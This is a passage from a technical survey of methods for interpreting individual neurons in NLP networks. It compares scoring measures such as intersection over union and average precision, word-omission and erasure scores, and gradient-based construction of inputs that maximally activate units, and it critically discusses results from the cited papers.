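Sajjad and colleagues object that the replicated text is often ungrammatical and may pick out units that respond to repetition rather than to the concept. Another result from Na and colleagues strengthens this worry. They call a unit interpretable if a repeated concept activates it more than its top natural sentences do, and more than 90 per cent of units met this criterion. The test therefore routinely produces higher activations than the units reached on real text, which makes it hard to know how the result carries over to such text, although the units could all be clean detectors that respond most strongly to input containing only their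 concept.

The best evidence against the objection is the inclusion set, which contains only natural sentences and still scores clearly above random ones. This test is still a little generous, because the training sentences include the top 10 that supplied the candidates. If a unit's concepts are phrases that occur only in those 10 sentences, its inclusion score is just the activation of sentences that Na and colleagues had selected for their high activation. Testing on new sentences would have avoided this problem.

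They did not start with replication. In an appendix they describe several alternatives that they tried first and rejected, all because these favoured long phrases:

- Pointwise mutual information compares how often a candidate occurs in the top sentences with how often it occurs in the corpus. A long phrase from a top sentence may well occur nowhere else, so it scores like the once-seen word in the pronoun example. Long phrases won even in the earliest layers, where a unit sees too few characters at once to recognise them.
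- Occlusion replaces the candidate with meaningless characters and measures how far the activation drops. Removing "hit the ball" also removes "hit", so the longer phrase tends to get the credit for the shorter one.
- Selectivity on the inclusion set has the same trouble with phrases that occur only once, for the reason given above.
- A single instance of each candidate gives longer phrases an advantage because they contain more material that could activate the unit.

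Replication removes the difference in length, which is a real gain. The cost is that the input no longer resembles language.

### Intersection over union

Where labels already exist, an analyst can score units on natural text directly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, turned both the unit and the concept into yes-or-no masks over the inputs and measured their overlap:

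$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}[M_n(x) \wedge C(x)]}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}[M_n(x) \vee C(x)]}$$

Here $M_n(x)$ is true if unit $n$'s activation on input $x$ is above a threshold, and $C(x)$ is true if the input has the concept. For images, they set the threshold so that only the top 0.5 per cent of activations exceeded it. For text, they examined units whose activations are either zero or positive, and set the threshold at zero.

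Concepts can also be combined with AND, OR and NOT. Testing every combination would take too long, so the program keeps only the ten best formulas at each step and extends each with one more concept. One image unit had "bullring" as its best single label, with a score of 0.05. With ten concepts the score rose to 0.17, and the formula showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Longer formulas nearly always score higher because the search can add whatever term helps, so part of any such increase comes only from the extra flexibility.

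The text network judged pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Its task was to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words (each in the premise or in the hypothesis) and how many words the two sentences share. Mu and Andreas searched 10,000 pairs and printed these examples among others:

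| Unit | Gist of the best formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 870 | "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis, with exceptions | 0.123 |
| 15 | eating, sitting or sleeping in the hypothesis | 0.239 |
| 99 | the sentences share most of their words, with exceptions | 0.118 |
| 473 | a noun in the premise, and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.586 |

Mu and Andreas label the unit with by far the highest score, 0.586, "unclear". Its formula must be true of most pairs, since nearly every premise contains a noun and few hypotheses contain the excluded words. If two unrelated conditions are each true of three quarters of the inputs, both hold for 56 per cent of inputs and at least one holds for 94 per cent, which gives an intersection over union of 0.60. In the pronoun example, chance would give only 0.03, so 0.36 there is much stronger evidence than 0.586 is here. An analyst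 should compare each score with what unrelated masks of the same sizes would produce.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ranked the units of three transformers by intersection over union and by the difference in mean activation, which is selectivity without the scaling. For parts of speech in BERT, the two rankings shared at most 30 per cent of their top units. The difference in means agreed much better with probes, sharing up to 66 per cent of its top units with one of them. Fan and colleagues suggest that intersection over union may select units that are often above the threshold whatever the concept. As they acknowledge, agreement between methods doesn't prove that either is right, but such a low overlap means that the choice of measure can largely determine which units an analyst studies.

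The same unit can also score differently depending on the threshold. Suppose that in the pronoun example the next 50 tokens below the top bin contain 20 more pronouns. Counting the top 100 tokens instead of the top 50 lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.60 but raises intersection over union from 0.36 to 0.43. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses two thresholds so that an analyst can score a band in the middle of the activation range, which would suit the food unit in the caption networks.

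### Average precision

Average precision doesn't require an activation threshold. The analyst ranks all inputs by the unit's activation, calculates precision at the position of each input that has the concept, and averages the results. If three of six sentences have the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average is 0.92. A unit scores 1 if its activation is higher on every sentence with the concept than on every sentence without it, however small the margin. Average precision corresponds to the area under the curve of precision against recall.

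Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated every unit as a ready-made classifier and scored it this way. They represented each sentence by the unit's highest activation on any of its tokens. Their data covered 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that don't. Of these, 1,344 are "sense" concepts, whose positive sentences use a keyword with a particular meaning and whose negative sentences lack the keyword. The other 297 are "homograph" concepts, whose negative sentences use the same keyword with a different meaning.

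A unit that responds only to a keyword's spelling could get a perfect score on a sense concept. Only the homographs test whether a unit responds differently to different meanings of the same word. In RoBERTa-large, a transformer similar to BERT, almost every sense concept had a unit that scored above 0.90, while the best scores for homographs varied widely. The best results are therefore mostly evidence that units detect particular words.

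To count a concept as acquired by a model, Suau and colleagues required at least one unit with an average precision of 0.997 for senses or 0.985 for homographs:

| Model | Sense concepts acquired (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts acquired (of 297) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-2 large | 202 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 197 | 15 |

They chose the thresholds that gave the strongest correlation between the share of acquired concepts and the models' results on standard language tasks. The average squared correlation was 0.83, and the thresholds hardly changed when they split the tasks at random. But each correlation is based on only four or five models, so the thresholds may not suit other models.

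Later papers have kept the measure but applied it differently. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores each sentence by the unit's activation at the final token instead of its highest activation, which could miss a unit that responds briefly in mid-sentence. *ExpertLens* (2025) counts a unit as an expert at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, all far below those of Suau and colleagues, so "expert unit" means quite different things in different papers.

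Average precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. A unit might be active on 90 per cent of sentences with a concept and 5 per cent of those without. If half of the sentences have the concept, the unit's precision is 0.95. If only one in a hundred has it, as might happen in ordinary text, precision falls to 0.15, because most of the sentences that activate the unit now lack the concept. A high score on a balanced set therefore doesn't mean that a unit's top contexts in a real corpus would contain the concept as often.

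One remedy is to report response rates alongside the ranking. For sparse autoencoder features, *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) gives average precision and the probability that a feature is active when the concept is present and when it is absent. In the pronoun example, if "active" means in the top bin, those rates would be 0.40 and 0.01. Unlike precision, they don't change just because the concept becomes more or less common.

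### Which measures detect a wrong concept

A good measure should give a lower score to a concept that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that is active on dogs and cats. Every image in its top list shows an animal, so "animal" gets the same perfect precision as "pet", although the unit is not active on bears or flamingos. Recall fails to penalize a concept that is too narrow, such as "dog", which gets a perfect score because the unit is active on all dogs, although it is active on cats too.

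They turned this into two tests for 18 measures. They started with a concept that fits a unit, then either randomly removed half of its labels, which makes it too narrow, or doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct concepts above the incorrect ones.

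| Measure | Units whose score fell: labels removed | Units whose score fell: labels added | Ranking of known concepts (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Difference in means | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Average precision, as in Suau and colleagues | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Correlation between activation and label | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

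(The names need care. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction, so they swap "precision" and "recall", and they call Suau's measure "inverse AUPRC". The table uses the names from the pronoun example.)

Precision, the only measure a top-K list provides, never fell when the concept became too broad, and it did worst of these six on known concepts. The difference in means also fails, because it barely changes when half of a rare concept's labels are removed at random. The average over the remaining half stays about the same, and the unlabelled occurrences join a group of other inputs so large that they barely change its average. Selectivity probably has the same problem, because dividing by a unit's range doesn't change how concepts rank for that unit.

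Average precision is a borderline case because it passed the test on real units but failed a theoretical version when the concept covered exactly half of the data. In that case, doubling the labels covers all the data, so any ranking is perfect. Its weak result on known concepts is a more serious problem. Correlation did best overall, and it needs no threshold because it uses the activations themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and advise against relying solely on any measure that fails them.

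They also recommend scoring a concept on different data from the data that suggested it. This matters most when the search is large. Suau and colleagues compared 414,720 units in GPT-2 large for each concept, using at most 2,000 sentences, and kept the best score. With that many candidates, some units will separate the sentences unusually well by luck, and their scores would probably drop on new sentences.

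## Removing words to see what a sentence representation depends on

Scores such as mutual information or average precision show which words tend to occur where a unit's activation is high, but not which words caused the activation. In a recurrent network, the cause may lie several words back. A more direct test is to delete a word and run the sentence through the network again. Kádár and colleagues did this with the captions, but measured the effect on the whole hidden state rather than on single units.

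### The omission score

The caption networks read an end-of-sentence symbol after the last word, and the hidden state at that symbol, $h_{end}$, represents the whole sentence. For word $i$ of sentence $S$, the omission score is

$$\mathrm{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{end}(S),\, h_{end}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without that word. Suppose a network with two units ends at (1, 0) after "the black dog is running" and at (0.8, 0.6) after "the dog is running". Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.8, and the omission score of "black" is 0.2. A score of zero means that the state points in the same direction with or without the word.

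In the journal version, the main example is the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". VISUAL's scores are high for "baby" and "bed" and somewhat raised for "laptop". Kádár and colleagues then used VISUAL to retrieve the best-matching photograph, which showed a baby on a bed with a laptop for the full caption and an adult man lying on a bed when "baby" was removed. In a second example, from the preprint, deleting "pizza" changed the retrieved photograph from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes. The score only compares hidden states, but these retrievals show that in these two cases the change also reached the network's output.

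The score requires only one fixed-size vector per sentence, so it also works for non-recurrent networks. *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents* (2023) uses a related score for transformers, based on the cosine similarity between averages of their hidden states.

### Grouping the scores by category

Because one caption is weak evidence about a network, Kádár and colleagues grouped the scores by part-of-speech tag and by dependency label, and plotted the distribution for each label that occurred at least 1,250 times. This extends the test from single sentences to a corpus, so the analyst can examine how much sentence representations depend on nouns or determiners in general.

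VISUAL depends mostly on nouns, less on adjectives, still less on verbs, and little on nearly everything else. TEXTUAL and the separate language model, LM, are sensitive to most kinds of word. Compared with VISUAL, TEXTUAL gives relatively more weight to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. LM differs little from TEXTUAL but gives slightly more weight to function words, perhaps because TEXTUAL shares its embeddings with VISUAL.

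These associations are relative. Suppose VISUAL's typical scores are 0.40 for nouns and 0.02 for determiners, and TEXTUAL's are 0.10 and 0.08. The ratio of the two networks' scores then associates determiners with TEXTUAL, although TEXTUAL depends more on nouns than on determiners.

The low scores for verbs are a little surprising, since predicting a picture should require understanding the whole caption. Kádár and colleagues suggest that image prediction is a poor way to learn verbs. Alternatively, the nouns may make the verb easy to guess, as "man", "wave" and "surfboard" do for "riding". Deleting the verb might then change little even in a network that represented verbs well.

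LM's scores are also higher overall than TEXTUAL's, which Kádár and colleagues take as a sign that LM is more sensitive to changes in its input. But cosines also depend on any component that all of a network's states share. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of both vectors in the example above gives (4, 0) and (3.8, 0.6). Their difference is unchanged, but the omission score falls from 0.2 to 0.012. It's therefore safer to compare categories within a network than overall scores between networks.

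### Whether anything besides the word matters

The pattern for VISUAL could arise simply because words like "dog" always have high scores and words like "the" always have low ones, whatever their role in the sentence. To test this, Kádár and colleagues fitted four linear regressions that predict a word's omission score. The first uses only the word. The second adds its position, the third adds its dependency label instead, and the fourth uses all three. Position has seven values: the first three places in the caption, the last three, and the middle. The regressions also include interactions, so "dog" can have a different score as a subject than as an object.

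They fitted the regressions on 100,000 words and used the remaining 160,000 or so to calculate R², the share of the variation in the scores that a regression explains. As a baseline they added SUM, a network that predicts the image from the sum of the word embeddings and so has no access to word order.

| R² when the regression uses | VISUAL | TEXTUAL | LM | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.490 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 0.654 |
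| Word and position | 0.506 | 0.703 | 0.586 | 0.661 |
| Word and dependency label | 0.515 | 0.451 | 0.415 | 0.670 |
| All three | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.601 | 0.670 |

Adding position nearly doubles R² for TEXTUAL and raises it by more than half for LM. In both language models, words near the end of the caption have higher scores. Kádár and colleagues point out that the score compares states at the end of the sentence, and that a language model mostly needs recent words to predict the next one.

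The GRU's update rule shows how earlier words can fade. If a unit's gate stays at 0.3, the unit keeps 0.7 of its old value at each step, so a difference from five words back shrinks to 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent of its original size. With the gate at 0.05, 77 per cent would remain. These figures exclude anything the network feeds back in through the candidate value. VISUAL makes its only prediction at the end, so it benefits more from retaining information about early words.

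A low score for an early word in TEXTUAL therefore doesn't show that the word was unimportant. "The" may have strongly affected the prediction of the next word before its effect faded. Comparing the network's predictions immediately after the deleted word would be a fairer test for a language model. The distributions by category also don't control for position, so a category that usually comes late in a caption will have higher scores in TEXTUAL and LM for that reason alone.

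Using all three predictors raises VISUAL's R² by only 0.033. Kádár and colleagues note that the dependency label helps more than position (0.515 against 0.506), and they take this as a hint that syntactic structure matters beyond word order. This is hard to accept because the label has the same 0.009 advantage in SUM, which can't represent syntax or word order. SUM's R² rises by 0.016 in total, which they attribute to test words that the regression had not seen before. Whatever the cause, it could account for about half of VISUAL's gain too.

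They also suggest that VISUAL's unexplained variation may come from further structural features. That is possible, but a third of the variation is also unexplained in SUM, which only adds up word embeddings. Removing "dog" from a sum of four embeddings usually changes its direction more than removing it from a sum of twelve, so a caption's length and its other words affect the score even without any grammar.

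Individual words are better evidence. Kádár and colleagues looked for common words where knowing the dependency label most improved predictions of the word's score, and plotted seven of them, including "baby", "dog" and "zebra". In VISUAL, all seven score high as a subject or root and low as a conjunct, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". The differences are large, though these are the most favourable cases. Captions also tend to name the main object first, so grammar partly coincides with position, and VISUAL gives extra weight to words at the beginning.

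Position is less likely to explain one case in the preprint. Nouns that modify another noun, such as "clock" in "clock tower", usually have low scores, but "water" has high scores in that role. Kádár and colleagues point to phrases such as "water balloon" and "water skiing", where the modifier changes what the picture shows.

### Broken sentences and redundant words

Deleting "baby" from the example caption leaves "a sits on a bed". The state might change because the caption no longer mentions a baby or because it is no longer grammatical, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. This matters for the main finding about TEXTUAL, since deleting a determiner or a preposition often makes a sentence ungrammatical without removing much meaning. Both pathways receive the same ungrammatical captions, so a stronger reaction in TEXTUAL still shows that the networks treat syntax differently,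 but it may not show that they keep different amounts of information about function words.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, compared deleting a word with replacing its embedding with zeros. They trained four recurrent networks to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb is singular or plural. The subject should matter most, so they checked how often removing it changed the network's score for its answer more than removing any other word. When the networks answered correctly, deletion picked out the subject in 79 to 81 per cent of cases, and zeroing did so in 85 to 91 per cent. Always choosing the word before the verb would succeed in about 66 per cent. Poerner and colleagues suspect that zeroing does better because a blank placeholder disturbs the syntax less than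 a missing word.

Networks can also behave strangely on incomplete input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took questions about a passage and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the network's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. So even when deleting a word has little effect, the remaining words may not be enough for a sensible answer.

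Many current tools replace tokens instead of deleting them because deletion produces text unlike the model's training data, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), the ranking of methods for scoring words changed considerably with the kind of replacement. A realistic substitute may also preserve some of the information that the analyst meant to remove, as *ICE* (2026) acknowledges. *ICE* recommends using at least two ways of removing words, comparing the results with random choices of words, and treating any disagreement as uncertainty. This advice seems right for omission scores too.

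Redundancy is a separate problem that better replacements don't solve. Suppose a network's state only records whether a caption mentions a vehicle. In "a car and a bus", deleting either noun leaves the state unchanged, so both score zero, although the state depends entirely on them. Redundancy may also explain why deleting "laptop" from the baby caption had only a small effect, since the next word is "computer".

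One remedy is to delete several words at once. Poerner and colleagues also scored each word by deleting every seven-word stretch that contained it and averaging the effects. They tested this on documents assembled from sentences with different topics or sentiments. A method succeeds on this test if the word it scores highest comes from a sentence that matches the network's answer. Longer deletions did better than single-word deletions in all ten networks. On subject–verb agreement, longer deletions did worse in nearly every network, and the LSTM's score was 66 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for single-word deletions. The best length therefore depends on whether the analyst is studying topic or syntax.

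A word's importance can depend heavily on which other words are present. When Feng and colleagues removed words from one question one at a time, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step but the least important at the third, after they had removed just one other word.

### From the whole state to outputs and units

The omission score measures how much the direction of the state changes, whether or not the network uses that change. If the network's output in the first example were three times the first unit plus the second, it would be 3 for (1, 0) and 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 for (0.8, 0.6). Removing the word would then have no effect on the output, even though the word's omission score is 0.2.

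Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, work this out for language models that choose between two answers. The log-odds of the answers are the dot product of the model's final representation with a fixed vector $v$. If deleting some text changes the representation by $\Delta z$, the log-odds change by

$$\Delta \ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

so a large change has no effect if it is at right angles to $v$. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and compared five open models in pairs. The size of the change was similar across models, with a median squared correlation of 0.84, but for its alignment with $v$ the figure was only 0.20. Two models can therefore look alike in how far a deletion moves their representations while differing in what it does to their answers.

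Cosine similarity may also be a poor measure of linguistic content. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found that the cosine similarity between different embeddings of a sentence did not predict how well the embeddings performed on linguistic tasks. They argue that the relevant information is in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine doesn't pick out.

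*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) instead measures the effect on the network's output directly. It defines a word's importance as the relative increase in the network's error when the word is erased, where the error is the negative log-probability of the correct label. If erasing a word lowers that label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the error rises from 0.105 to 0.693, so the word's importance is 5.6. Unlike the omission score, this measure requires labelled data, but it can distinguish helpful words from harmful ones. In a negative review that calls a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", "revelatory" has an importance of −0.90, meaning that erasing it reduces the error by 90%.

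A drawback of the relative scale is that it gives larger scores when the network starts out confident. If the probability had started at 0.99, the same fall to 0.5 would give an importance of 68. "Masterpiece" has an average importance of 104 in the best of Li and colleagues' three sentiment networks and 3.3 in the weakest. They conclude that the better network is more sensitive to sentiment words, but some of the gap could come from that network being more confident.

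They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision, which avoids the problem with redundant pairs. They applied erasure to single units too, by setting their activations to zero, which is now usually called ablation. Units can also be redundant. In one set of word embeddings, a single dimension dominated almost every task, but when they removed it and retrained the networks, another dimension took its place and accuracy did not drop.

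Ablating a unit tests what it contributes to the output. Deleting words can also test what a unit responds to, if the analyst records the change in that unit's activation instead of the cosine. The food unit in VISUAL would be a good candidate, since it peaked at "potatoes" in a caption that also mentioned broccoli. If deleting "broccoli" lowered the activation at "potatoes", that would be much better evidence than the unit's list of top contexts that it responds to combinations of foods.

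## Constructing inputs that activate a unit more than any found in the corpus

Searching a corpus and deleting words both start from existing text. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze instead constructed new word sequences to activate a unit as strongly as possible, a method called input optimisation. They distrusted corpus search because a corpus may lack two things.

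Ungrammatical text and text that combines unrelated concepts are both rare in a corpus of captions. Suppose a unit responds only to the words "pizza" and "sandwich". Its top contexts will still be well-formed phrases, because people write well-formed captions, and an analyst could conclude that the unit detects a grammatical construction. Now suppose a food word raises another unit's activation by 0.6 and a sports word raises it by 0.5. The unit would reach 1.1 on a caption with both, but few captions mention both, so its top 20 contexts could all be about food. Reading contexts from further down the ranking would reveal the sports words. It wouldn't show that the first unit ignores grammar, because the captions further down are well formed too.

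### Gradient ascent on words

Vision researchers already had a way to construct such inputs, called gradient ascent. They start from a random image, compute how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shift every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. After many rounds, the image might show the stripes that a unit responds to. This works because an image with slightly brighter pixels is still an image. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because moving slightly away from "dog" doesn't lead to another word.

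The network itself does compute with continuous numbers, though. A word enters it as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary: 1 for the current word and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the word's embedding. Poerner and colleagues tried four kinds of gradient ascent, all of which leave the network's weights unchanged:

- Free embeddings: adjust the embedding vectors directly, then replace each one with the nearest real word. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was only 0.24, so the words are a poor substitute for the vectors that activated the unit.
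- Unconstrained word weights: adjust the entries of the one-hot vectors, then keep the word with the largest entry at each position. Before that last step, one position might hold seven times "pizza" minus three times "dog", which is unlike any input from training.
- Softmax: convert the entries at each position into positive weights that sum to 1. This rules out extreme values, but the weight can still be spread over many words.
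- Gumbel softmax: add random noise to the softmax weights and gradually concentrate them on one word.

A mixture that spreads its weight over several words can activate a unit more than any of those words alone. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "pizza" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and a unit's activation is the product of the two numbers. Either word alone gives an activation of 0, while an even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.25. The softmax variant would converge to the mixture, and whichever word the analyst then picked from it would not activate the unit.

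The Gumbel softmax avoids this by making the input at each position close to a single word. If $\mathbf{p}_t$ holds the softmax weights at position $t$, the network receives

$$\mathbf{p}_t^{\text{gbl}} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{g}_t}{\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and each entry of $\mathbf{g}_t$ is random noise, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. With the noise set to zero, the formula raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here is what happens to three words with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

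| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the input is almost exactly one word. Without noise, this would always be the word with the largest softmax weight, so noise is added to let other words win sometimes. Suppose three words have softmax weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the noise is 1 for the second word and 0 for the others, the second word's weight in the input becomes 0.993. The noise is drawn from a distribution that makes each word's chance of winning equal to its softmax weight.

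The optimisation therefore tests inputs that are each close to a single word. In the pizza and dog example, every such input would give an activation close to zero, and the mixture would lose its advantage. Poerner and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it slowly (annealing), because using single words from the start makes the optimisation unstable.

### Constructed inputs against the corpus

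For the comparison, they built their own version of Imaginet and trained it on 566,435 captions. They tested the methods on 160 randomly chosen units in the projection layer, which turns a hidden state into the network's output. In VISUAL, a projection unit is one number in the predicted image vector. In TEXTUAL, it is one vocabulary word's score before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

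Single hidden units were too easy to maximize, because many inputs push them close to their maximum activation. Poerner and colleagues therefore grouped hidden units whose activations rise and fall together on the corpus, and tried to raise each group's mean activation.

The first three variants were not competitive with corpus search. The Gumbel softmax beat it in both layers of both pathways, with p below 0.001 in all four paired t-tests, which compare the two methods unit by unit or group by group. Some of the examples show how the inputs differ:

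| Unit | Best five words in the corpus | Activation | Constructed five words | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISUAL, 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| VISUAL, 657 | fighter jet flying in formation | 31.25 | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight | 37.82 |
| VISUAL, 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
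| TEXTUAL, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| TEXTUAL, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| TEXTUAL, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

(The misspellings come from the model's vocabulary.)

It isn't surprising that higher activations exist, since half a million captions contain only a few million five-word sequences, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰. But the inputs that produce them are hard to find, as the failure of the other three variants shows.

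### Function words and the "race" unit

The VISUAL examples support the worry about grammar. The corpus phrases contain "a", "and" and "in", but the constructed ones contain no function words. Poerner and colleagues report that function words are rare in VISUAL's optimal inputs generally, and conclude that VISUAL seems to ignore them. This fits the omission scores from Kádár and colleagues, who found that deleting a determiner or a preposition hardly changed VISUAL's final state.

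The constructed inputs would be weaker evidence on their own, because they are always five words long and a function word takes a place that could go to another content word. If "and" added 2 to the activation of the pizza unit and "calzone" added 10, the best input would leave out "and" even though the unit responds to it. Swapping or deleting the function words in a corpus phrase would directly test whether the unit responds to them.

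In TEXTUAL, some constructed inputs end in a grammatical sequence that leads up to the predicted word, such as "under an" before "umbrella" and "stares to their" before "left". Poerner and colleagues take this to confirm that the language model has learned some syntax. The model certainly uses function words, but it could have memorised "under an umbrella" as a phrase. The input for "race" ends in "enthusiast they", which does not lead into that word grammatically.

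They also use the "race" unit as an example of a unit that responds to more than one concept. The corpus phrase mentions only horse racing, while the constructed one adds motorcycles. Sajjad and colleagues describe this as discovering that a horse-racing neuron was really a general racing neuron. But this unit is the output score for the word "race", so its role was known in advance. The words about horses and motorcycles are contexts in which TEXTUAL predicts "race" as the next word. This is useful for understanding the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that constructed inputs can reveal the role of a hidden unit.

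The comparison also slightly understates what corpus search can reveal, because it sets the constructed phrase against only one phrase from the corpus. An analyst would normally read 20 or more contexts, which could easily include a motorcycle race.

### What a higher activation is worth

Poerner and colleagues state that they assume an input with higher activation represents the unit better. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues credit this work with interpreting neurons better than corpus search does, although Poerner and colleagues measured only activation. Sajjad and colleagues also warn that constructed text is often nonsensical and hard to analyse in isolation.

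The pizza unit shows why constructed inputs can be hard to interpret. Four of the words constructed for it are foods, but the first is "fangs". The unit may respond to teeth or biting, or "fangs" may just happen to raise the activation in a combination of words that never occurs in a caption. The network was trained only on real captions, so nothing constrained its response to such combinations. The corpus phrase activates the unit less, but it is the kind of text the network was built for.

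Taken literally, the assumption also implies that the best explanation of a unit may not consist of words. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) accept something close to this conclusion in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They object that the Gumbel softmax forces the input to become words, which rules out any optimum between words or far from them. For 924 randomly chosen units in BERT, they optimised the word weights at one position without constraints and never converted the result back into a word.

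These inputs reached an average activation of 42.5. The real word that activated each unit most, found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged 1.28, about 3 per cent as much. The optimised vectors were only slightly longer than word embeddings, so length doesn't explain the gap. The vectors' average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so the nearest word was hardly related. In 99.7 per cent of cases, a different word activated the unit most.

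Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explanations in terms of words are unfaithful to what single units encode. This seems too strong. In normal use, BERT only receives embeddings of real tokens, so a unit never reaches an activation that requires a vector far from all of them. If a unit responds more to "dog" than to any other word, that is a fact about how the model handles text, even if some artificial vector produces 30 times the activation. They also tested words in isolation, although BERT normally processes them in sentences, which might activate the units more strongly. They concede that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network without representing anything it learned.

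Their experiment with groups of units is more encouraging. They took 100 words and, for each, picked the units that the word activated most strongly relative to each unit's maximum over the vocabulary. They then optimised one input for the whole group and checked whether the original word was its nearest neighbour among BERT's 30,522 tokens:

| Units in the group | Original word is the nearest | Activation from the optimised input, relative to the word |
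|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.3 times |
| 100 | 48% | 2.8 times |
| 250 | 67% | 1.9 times |
| 450 | 65% | 1.7 times |

For the "crowd" group, the words nearest to the constructed input were "crowd", "crowds" and "audience". Larger groups allow fewer strange solutions, because one input has to activate all the units at once. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 units. But they acknowledge that their method is circular, because they chose each group using the word that they later recovered. The result may only show that the activations of 250 units are enough to identify the word that produced them, just as 250 body measurements would identify a person even though none of them encodes the person's identity.

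### Keeping the text fluent

Another way to exclude strange solutions is to require readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did this for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, by trading activation against fluency. Their objective for a text $\mathbf{t}$ is

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{t})$$

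where $f$ is the unit's activation and CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. More predictable text has a lower cross-entropy. Twelve-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of text that they also used for corpus search, average 3.7. Thompson and colleagues count anything below 6 as roughly within the range of normal text.

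One constructed text ends in "so for example" and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. Another, mostly garbled characters before "example", has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. Each text's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. The garbled text scores higher when λ is 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher when λ is 1 (3.86 against 2.00). No single value of λ suits every unit, so the search uses eight values at once and the analyst chooses from the results.

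The search only tries texts made of real tokens. It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a chatbot produce harmful text. At each step, the program uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would improve the objective most. It then generates 32 variants of each current text, each with one token replaced, runs them through the model and keeps the best text for each value of λ. Because the gradients only suggest candidates, it doesn't matter that they point to embeddings that don't correspond to any token.

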